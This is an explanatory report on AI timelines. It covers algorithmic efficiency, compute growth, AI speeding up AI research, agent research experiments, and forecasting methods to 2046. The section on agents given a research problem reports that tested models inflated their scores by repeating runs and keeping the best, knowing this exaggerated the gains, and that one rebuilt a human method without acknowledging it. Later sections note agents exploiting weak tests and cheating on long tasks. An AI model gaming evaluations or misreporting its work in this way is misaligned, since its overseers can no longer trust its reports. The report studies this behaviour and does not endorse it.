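A model's ability depends on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains this with a curve of ability against training compute. A better method shifts the whole curve, so reaching the same ability takes less compute. A developer that doubles its compute and adopts a method three times as efficient gets the same result as it would from six times the compute with the old method.

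Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast efficiency is growing. They combined results from 38 tests into a single score S for each model, and assumed that

S = k ln F + b

where F is the number of training operations, k is how much compute helps and b is the quality of the method. Rearranging gives the compute needed for a given score:

F = e^((S − b)/k)

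If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The value of k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation was trained with one recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

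On the same scale, GPT-5 scored 1.05 points above GPT-4, a gain that would have required about 500 times as much compute if compute alone had produced it. The estimate of sixfold yearly progress is very uncertain because the three Llama generations gave different values of k. Ho and colleagues give a plausible range from no improvement to fiftyfold improvement a year.

### Why the published figures disagree

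Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), where a commenter replied that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded it.

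A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs little compared with Anthropic's budget. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 20% of that, Fu's figure, 100,000 chips would need about 58 days. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $280 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year. The rest of that spending pays for experiments, other models and serving customers.

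In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They studied 809 models released up to March 2025 and attributed 80–90% of the best models' performance to training compute. Shared improvements in methods cut the compute needed for a given exam score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, but the compute used to train the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold.

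The difference in dates explains part of the disagreement, since Kaplan's figures include 2026, but estimates of compute may explain more. The earlier of the two top models, Llama 2 70B, took about 8 × 10²³ operations to train, so a 5,000-fold rise implies roughly 4 × 10²⁷ for GPT-4.5. Most of 2026's Claude models used less than a fortieth of that. OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, and Kaplan says that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. If estimates for other companies' models are also too high, the study overstates compute's contribution.

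In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the price of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. This is the price users pay to run a finished model, and it can fall without any gain in training efficiency. For example, a developer could halve a model's size and train it on twice as many tokens. Training compute would stay the same, but each answer would cost about half as much to produce. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins also reduce prices. Multiplying the 13-fold and sixfold figures would therefore count some improvements twice.

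The rate at which costs fall also depends on the test. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, much faster than the average. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold a year on another.

Estimates of training efficiency also differ because some include catching up with existing models, which is easier than improving the best one. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a low exam score fell 50-fold among major developers, far more than the 7.5-fold shared improvement. According to a reply to the forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, such comparisons also depend on the starting point, because it is easy to improve on a model whose makers wasted a lot of compute.

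At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, apart from the well-tuned transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* attributes most of the gains called algorithmic to better training data. If so, efficiency growth depends partly on the supply of good data as well as on new ideas.

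### Three cases to 2046

The table combines the 2.6-fold yearly growth in computing capacity with the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, starting at the end of 2026. It assumes that the compute for training the best model grows as fast as total capacity. In the first case, both stop growing at the end of 2030. In the second, both grow at full speed until then, after which the number of doublings per year halves every four years. In the third, both continue to grow at the same rates throughout. The fifth column converts the total into steps as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, using the formula of Ho and colleagues. The last column assumes that efficiency grows 30% a year instead of sixfold, slowed or stopped in the same way.

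| Case | Compute | Efficiency | Total multiple | GPT-4-to-GPT-5 steps | Total with 30% efficiency growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth ends in 2030 | 46 | 1,300 | 59,000 | 1.8 | 130 (0.8 steps) |
| Growth slows | 1,600 | 1.1 million | 1.8 billion | 3.4 | 13,000 (1.5 steps) |
| Growth continues | 200 million | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 7 × 10²³ | 8.8 | 4 × 10¹⁰ (3.9 steps) |

The third case is impossible for efficiency as well as for compute. It would reduce the operations needed for a 10²⁶-operation training run to 27 billion, too few to read each of K2-Horizon's 17 trillion training tokens once. The second case is less extreme but still optimistic. It implies that by 2046, one of today's chips running at full speed could do the equivalent of a 10²⁶-operation training run in about 26 hours.

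The first case may be too pessimistic, because researchers would probably keep finding better methods after spending levelled off. Growth could also stop earlier by choice. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

In all three cases, the efficiency assumption accounts for most of the difference between the high and low totals, and efficiency is also the input that researchers measure least well. Nobody knows how many steps AGI would take. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 didn't improve long-term memory storage, so more steps of the same kind might not improve it either.

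### How much of the progress is scaling?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls compute scaling "the key to AI progress", while Kaplan attributes most of that progress to algorithms. If Kaplan is right, scaling in the strict sense, with the method unchanged, explains less than half of the recent gains. Those gains would still count as a success for deep learning on the wide reading.

The contributions of more compute and better algorithms are hard to separate because some methods help more at larger scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments in which the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer at the smaller scale would gain a factor of 6, and keeping the LSTM but using 100 times more compute would gain a factor of 100. Doing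 both would gain a factor of 2,800, rather than the 600 from multiplying the separate gains, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

Finding better methods takes compute too, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

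With ten times the labour and no extra compute, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. This estimate depends on assumed exponents, but Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If compute stopped growing in 2030, efficiency gains would therefore probably slow too, even if AI systems were doing much of the research.

If progress depends heavily on new algorithms, the argument that scaling laws lead to AGI is weaker. Those laws describe what happens when a developer enlarges a model without changing the method, so they cannot predict when someone will find a better method. The objection that AGI would cost too much is also weaker, because cost estimates usually assume a fixed method too.

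## Could present AI systems find the methods that are missing?

Even if present methods lack an ingredient of general intelligence, AGI could still arrive fairly soon, because AI systems built with those methods may help researchers find what is missing. For example, a model that can't learn after training could still write the code and run the experiments that lead to one that can. In that case, the limits of today's methods would delay AGI only until researchers found better methods, and AI might make that delay much shorter.

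Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that it already delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems. It expects that this trend, with enough compute, could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and develops its own successor without human help. It says that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Finding a missing method requires less than that, because people could still choose the questions, and one or two discoveries might be enough.

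The argument still requires that AI systems can produce research ideas and judge which ones work, and that researchers have enough compute to test them. It also requires AI to speed up the search at least as fast as new ideas become harder to find.

The argument also assumes that there is a method to find. If Landgrebe and Smith were right that AGI is mathematically impossible, or van Rooij and colleagues were right that no feasible method can learn human-level behaviour, faster research would make no difference. The argument is also weaker if research itself requires whatever present AI systems lack. Cao believes that a network with fixed weights cannot form truly new ideas. If so, people would have to supply the new idea at their own speed, while AI sped up the rest.

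### How many years a faster search would save

Suppose finding the missing methods would take 20 years at the present pace. If AI made all of that research twice as fast, it would take 10 years, and if AI made it five times as fast, it would take four.

Some of the work can't go faster, such as building a power station or watching how an agent copes with a year in a real job. If B of the 20 years consist of such work,

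wait = B + (20 − B)/f

| Research speed-up, f | Wait if nothing is fixed | Wait if 5 years are fixed | Wait if 10 years are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 years | 12.5 years | 15 years |
| 5 | 4 years | 8 years | 12 years |
| 10 | 2 years | 6.5 years | 11 years |
| No limit | 0 | 5 years | 10 years |

If a research programme would take twenty years and AI can speed up only ten of them, a fivefold speed-up cuts those ten years to two, so even an unlimited speed-up would save only two more. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that the physicists at Los Alamos would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time by thinking twice as fast. Most of the project's money went on factories that made uranium and plutonium.

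The formula also treats every year of research as the same amount of work. But later ideas tend to take more work than earlier ones, and the field has kept up its pace by hiring more people. If the work done each year would have grown by 20% a year without AI, twenty years would contain about 187 times the first year's work, with 61% of it in the last five years. If researchers using AI did twice as much work each year as they would have done without it, they would finish in 16.3 years instead of 20. If they did five times as much, they would finish in 11.7. They would save more time if the speed-up kept growing.

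How long the missing methods would take to find at the present pace matters just as much. If it would take a century, they would not arrive until 2046 even if all of the work went five times faster.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

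The main evidence that METR could publish comes from an Anthropic index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score of Anthropic's best models has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

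METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) infers from these figures that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the simplest version of the model above, a lasting 1.7-fold speed-up would cut a 20-year wait to about 12 years.

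Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to defend the view that there was a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise no change of pace, though Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see it that way.

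#### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

If overall progress has doubled in speed, AI must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. Progress comes from growth in compute as well as from better methods, and AI help doesn't make compute grow faster. With the yearly growth rates estimated earlier, 2.6-fold for compute and sixfold for efficiency, doubling the total requires efficiency to improve x times as fast, where

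2(ln 2.6 + ln 6) = ln 2.6 + x ln 6

which gives x = 2.5. Better methods in turn depend on research compute as well as on labour, as in Tadepalli's model. If the two matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labour, so the labour has to be 2.5², or about six, times as productive.

This follows the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the faster pace has already used up some of the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally estimate that they get about a twelvefold benefit from internal models.

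If these figures are right, AI already makes researchers far more productive, but most of that gain does not carry over to the finished model. By the same calculation, research labour would have to become about 50 times as productive to make overall progress five times as fast, assuming ideas do not become harder to find. More compute for experiments would reduce the productivity increase needed.

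It is also unclear whether the doubling extends to discovering new kinds of method. METR measured tasks with clear answers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers did describe "signs of life". The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers Claude able to do the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. Those few decisions may determine whether anyone looks for the missing methods in the right place.

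OpenAI's position in July 2026 was similar. It announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. But the company judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that no model in the GPT-5.6 family reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Agents given a research problem of their own

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether models could find a new training method without human help. The researchers chose a recent human invention called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the paper on it, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

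On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. After the researchers adjusted for the slowdown and excluded improvements that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best. If chance typically moves a run's score up or down by one point, the best of ten identical runs will average 1.5 points above the true level. The models' reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

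Newer models, whose training data probably included the paper, did better but still fell short of the original result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but abandoned the attempt after several failed experiments. The models had trouble both coming up with a good idea and implementing one.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used broader questions. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional GPU credits and full internet access to answer each question and write a paper. The original authors graded the agent's papers as if reviewing for the conference and gave them 2 and 1 out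 of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human researchers, but they dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial data sets. Within ten hours they had abandoned their most ambitious aims, and they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later criticised, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. In a repeat on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

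Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach. But blind review is not obviously better. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated.

Both tests set a high standard because they compared agents with human work that had already succeeded, and most human research projects don't produce a method worth copying. Both also used models that developers had replaced by late 2026, and Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. The results are good evidence that agents could not do this work reliably in mid-2026, but weak evidence about what they will be able to do over the next twenty years.

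### Can many attempts make up for poor judgement?

A company could accept a low success rate and run many attempts. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, one attempt at Epoch AI's task costs about $6,000 in compute. If one attempt in 1,000 produced a valuable method, 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one. They would cost $18 million, which Anthropic currently spends on compute in a few hours.

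The company would then have to find the good methods among the failures. Suppose 3,000 attempts contain three good methods, and a quick check approves all three but also 1% of the useless ones. The company is left with 33 candidates, of which 30 are worthless. If the improvement can be measured, the company can test those 33 again more carefully, so poor judgement adds expense but doesn't stop it from finding the good methods. Poor judgement matters much more when nobody can write a program to score the result.

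Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical of this strategy. He argues that agents working in parallel solve many problems faster but are much less help in solving harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether. Roughly 10,000 agents produced an important result on the Navier–Stokes problem, but we can't tell from this how much their number contributed. A mathematical proof is also easier to check than a claim about how to build a better AI system.

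Naam also cites figures from inside OpenAI, where the use of AI tokens per researcher grew 124-fold but the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. On those figures, each doubling of tokens went with about 7% more experiments. The comparison may understate the benefit, because AI could help people choose better experiments without running more of them. A shortage of chips would also limit the number of experiments however good the help was, but that compute bottleneck would be no less of a problem for the argument.

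#### A feedback loop

Naam mainly argues against an intelligence explosion, in which each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner. Suppose, for example, that every doubling of efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling also takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it takes 1.5/2, or three quarters, as long. The intervals then shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into four times the length of the first. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down.

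Naam tentatively estimates that the measured loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. METR's later assessment counts against one of his points. He cites Anthropic as reporting that stronger AI had been key to maintaining the pace of progress, but METR found that the pace had roughly doubled. One doubling doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, since a single large improvement in AI tools could speed up research once without leading to further speedups.

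A lasting doubling of research speed would bring some discoveries forward by years, even if it never led to another doubling. Naam's case is therefore stronger against predictions of runaway progress than against the claim that AI will help fill gaps in present methods. It is still relevant to that claim if filling a gap requires a conceptual breakthrough, because he doubts that more copies of today's models would produce one.

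### Improving the recipe or replacing it

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes four routes by which AI might progress from AGI to artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system more capable than large human organisations. The routes are more scaling, new paradigms, large groups of cooperating agents, and recursive improvement. They can operate at the same time, and progress on one may speed up the others.

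The DeepMind researchers' subject is what comes after AGI, but they also assess present methods. They see a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe, with its frozen weights, is not enough for AGI, though some prominent people disagree, including those who think AGI has already arrived. The missing ingredients they list include much longer working memory, continual learning and dependable decisions in interactive environments. They describe work on these ingredients as "evolutions" of the current paradigm and expect some of them to be necessary. Paradigm shifts are larger changes, such as a completely new architecture or way of training, and the researchers consider them nearly impossible to predict.

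AI research agents look much more useful for evolutions. Continual learning, for example, can be scored by teaching a model 100 new skills one after another and then testing it on all of them. Agents do well when they have a score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including making small language models train faster and using weaker models to train stronger ones. If the missing ingredients can all be scored in this way, the failures on open-ended research matter less. Someone still has to write a test that measures the right thing, because agents readily exploit weak tests, as Epoch AI's models did.

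A new paradigm is harder to find with this kind of search because its advantage may appear only at large scale, much as the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with compute. An agent that tested thousands of designs with small models could reject one that would have performed best at full size.

Genewein and colleagues claim much less about the feedback loop than Naam does. They think AI research could accelerate explosively, fade out fairly quickly or do anything in between, because there is no historical case to estimate from. They also expect practical limits to stop any explosive growth long before the point where it would mathematically become infinite. On groups of agents, they suggest that human teams benefit partly from their members' different specialities, and leave open whether many copies of one language model can benefit in the same way.

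Their figures also suggest that the bottleneck may move from thinking of ideas to testing them. They estimate that the computing cost of a given AI task falls at least fourfold a year, from better hardware and more efficient models together, while hardware alone gives about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year. If both trends lasted ten years, a laboratory could, for the same money, have today's models think through about a million times as many research ideas, but run only about 58 times as many experiments that each need a fixed amount of computation. Researchers could test more ideas than that if they learned to predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

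## What do forecasts for the next twenty years rest on?

No theory connects compute, algorithms or the speed of research to a date for AGI, so forecasters rely on cruder evidence. They count the years in which researchers have failed to build it, extend recent trends, compare computers with brains, multiply the estimated probabilities of the steps it would require, or ask people who know the field. Their forecasts range from a 0.4% chance by 2043 to a more than 50% chance before 2028, partly because they define AGI differently.

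### Seventy years without AGI

AI research began as a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2026 it has gone 70 years without producing a system that most people accept as AGI. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns such a record into a forecast. Suppose every year has the same chance p of producing AGI, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely. The chance of N failed years in a row is the average of (1 − p)^N over all those values, which is 1/(N + 1). Dividing the chance of N + M failures by the chance of N failures gives the chance that the next M years fail too, so

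P(AGI in the next M years) = 1 − (N + 1)/(N + M + 1) = M/(N + M + 1)

With N = 70 and M = 20, this is 20/91, or 22%.

The answer depends on the start date because each year without AGI is evidence that p is small. Someone who starts counting in 2012, when deep learning took off, has seen only 14 failures and gets a 57% chance of AGI within twenty years. The later date is defensible because a failure in 1960, on a computer far weaker than a phone, is poor evidence about what a modern data centre can do. But restarting the count after each technical advance would always produce an optimistic forecast.

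*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) identifies a more basic fault in Laplace's rule, which gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out that, under this rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. In a forum discussion, *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, Davidson adds that the early forecasts also depend on what counts as one attempt. If each day is an attempt, the chance of AGI in the first year rises to 99.7%. After 70 years without AGI, counting attempts by day or by year gives the same 22% chance of AGI in the next twenty.

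Davidson's remedy is to choose a lower chance for the first year, 1/X, by looking at how long other ambitious technologies took. The simplest version of this changes the formula to

P(AGI in the next M years) = M/(X + N + M − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case X = 2. Davidson favours values of X between 100 and 1,000, with 300 in the middle. The table gives the chance of AGI in the twenty years to 2046.

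| Start of the count | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1/100 | First-year chance of 1/300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 (first digital computers) | 20% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 1956 (Dartmouth) | 22% | 11% | 5.1% |
| 2000 | 43% | 14% | 5.8% |
| 2012 | 57% | 15% | 6.0% |

The start date matters much less in the last column, because 70 failures are no surprise if success was always unlikely in any one year. The results there depend mainly on X, which Davidson chose by judgement.

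Davidson also tried counting attempts by effort instead of calendar year. If each 1% increase in the compute used for the largest AI system is one attempt, rapid growth produces many attempts in a few years, and the central estimate for 2036 rises from 4% to 15%. He combined several versions and got 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Beckstead cited an 8% estimate of this kind when he explained the Future Fund's odds.

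The weakest assumption is that no other information about AI matters, including what current systems can do. The calculation would give the same answer for 2046 if the best system of 2026 were still a chess program. Epoch AI wrote in 2022 that this omission made the near-term figures too high, because the systems of that time were so far from AGI. Now that AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems, it probably makes those figures too low.

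### The time-horizon trend

Trends use the evidence that base rates leave out, and forecasters rely most on METR's time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. To estimate how long its software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks take people, METR mostly uses the times of paid professionals with about five years' experience on average. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

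S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/T)^β)

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is T. It measures how difficult a task the agent can do, and the agent itself usually works several times faster than a person. Nor does it mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

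METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) put the post-2023 doubling time at about 129 days as of October, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. At that rate, the horizon grows roughly sevenfold each year. In February 2026, METR measured a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The table extends the trend from there, counting 2,000 working hours in a year.

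| Length of task | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Autumn 2028 | Early 2030 |
| A 30-year career (60,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Autumn 2032 |

On either trend, agents would complete career-length tasks half the time well before 2046. But this extrapolates from tasks that take hours to tasks that take years, and nobody has the tests to check it. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because its collection has few tasks that the newest models fail. METR had published no horizon for several later models, including GPT-5.5. Cheating also inflates the results on longer tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

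Real work is also messier than the tests. METR's tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that a program can't score. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and their measured performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

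A lower starting level alone would not delay AGI for long. If AI's time horizon for some kind of work is 100 times shorter than for software but doubles at the same speed, it is 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years and four months. If it is 1,000 times shorter, it is three and a half years behind. A much longer delay would require AI to improve more slowly at messy work, or messy work to depend on an ability that is not improving at all. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, which is some evidence against slower improvement, but time horizon measurements can't rule out a missing ability such as continual learning.

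The shape of the curve is also uncertain. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity. An S-shaped curve looks almost the same in its early stages, so the data cannot yet show where a slowdown would begin. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a forum post, estimates recent growth at closer to tenfold a year. It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the compute budget and can no longer expand so fast. Even so, according to the post, the current rate suggests AGI in about three years.

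#### From automated coding to AGI

The AI Futures Project, the research group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has built a forecast partly on METR's trend. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A later milestone is AI at least as good as top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, which is more demanding than this report's definition of AGI.

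The AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* did. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for expert-level AI moved about a year and a half earlier. The main reasons were METR's faster trend and the usefulness of new coding agents. Small changes in the inputs can shift the dates by months. For example, lengthening the present doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moves Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028.

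By mid-2026 the group had become less satisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project now gives more weight to uplift, the factor u by which AI speeds up programmers. If u − 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((u_goal − 1)/(u_now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled programmers' speed (u = 2), that d was 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to u = 20. These estimates give a wait of 21 months, until about spring 2028. If the present speed-up were only 1.2, the wait would be 33 months. If d were 10 months, it would be 42 months. The inputs depend heavily on programmers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, but even large errors move the forecast by only a few years. An end to the exponential growth could move it much further.

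A third method, based on AI companies' revenue, gave a similar date. All three methods extend a period of fast growth and would fail if it ended, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. To allow for unknown errors, Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, lowered the model's probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. The forecasts also assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown by governments or companies.

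### Comparing computers with brains

In her 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate when somebody could afford to train AI that would transform the economy, using the brain as a guide to how much compute this would take. A commonly used estimate is that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds, so a brain would perform about 6 × 10²³ operations while growing up.

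Developers have already passed this figure. The formula C = 6ND gives about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations for K2-Horizon's text-prediction training, counting only the 23 billion parameters in use for each token. K2-Horizon isn't AGI, so a childhood's worth of computation is not enough with present methods. A child also starts with what evolution supplied. Cotra's highest anchor was the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history, around 10⁴¹ operations, and she put most of the probability on amounts between the childhood and evolution figures.

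Combining these amounts with forecasts of cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets gave a median of 2052. In Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts, the model's estimates are an 8% chance by 2030 and a 47% chance by 2050. Cotra's own median there was 2040, which differs from the model's because a forecaster can consider evidence that a model leaves out.

How much computation the brain performs is very uncertain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a single chip would match the lower estimate of about 10¹⁵, but matching 10²⁰ would take 100,000 chips at $200,000 an hour. An AI system may also need far more or far less computation than a brain for the same work. Forecasts based on biological anchors also assume that researchers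 will have a suitable method by the time they can afford to run it.

### A chain of ten steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. Sanders worked at OpenAI, and both thought AGI likely in the long run. The contest's definition of AGI covers cost as well as ability, and they added the requirement that the AI be in use on a large scale by 2043. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

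| Condition by 2043 | Probability | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Disputed |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | Shown in some small games, with frozen weights |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Price of a given test score falling about 13-fold a year |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | Training data for physical action still scarce |
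| Chip and power production expands massively | 46% | AI computing capacity up 2.6-fold in a year, despite shortages |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | No derailment so far |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | No derailment so far |
| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | No derailment so far |
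| **All ten** | **0.4%** | |

The product of ten probabilities is small unless nearly all of them are high. Ten steps at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% each give 11%. The 0.4% estimate corresponds to an average of about 58% per step.

The multiplication is correct if each probability really is conditional on the earlier successes, but people find such probabilities hard to estimate. Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build, with equal odds. If it is easy, each of five technical steps has a 90% chance, and if it is hard, each has 20%. Someone who looks at any one step will say 55%, and multiplying five of those gives 5%. The true chance that all five succeed is

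(0.9⁵ + 0.2⁵)/2 = 30%

because one success is evidence that the easy case is true. After the first step succeeds, the chance of the second rises from 55% to 77%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they allowed for this problem. They assumed, for example, that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories much faster but also face more risk of war and regulation. Their low probabilities for affordable running costs and sufficient chip production may still partly count the same obstacle twice, because both depend on how much computation AGI needs. If it needs little, running costs are low and fewer new factories are necessary.

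Some steps are also avoidable. A model that learned a skill more slowly than a person could still be useful, because a company has to train it only once and can then copy it. Transforming the economy requires robots, low cost and mass production, but AGI as this report defines it does not. Removing those three steps from the essay's calculation raises the result to 9%, and counting only the two software steps gives 24%.

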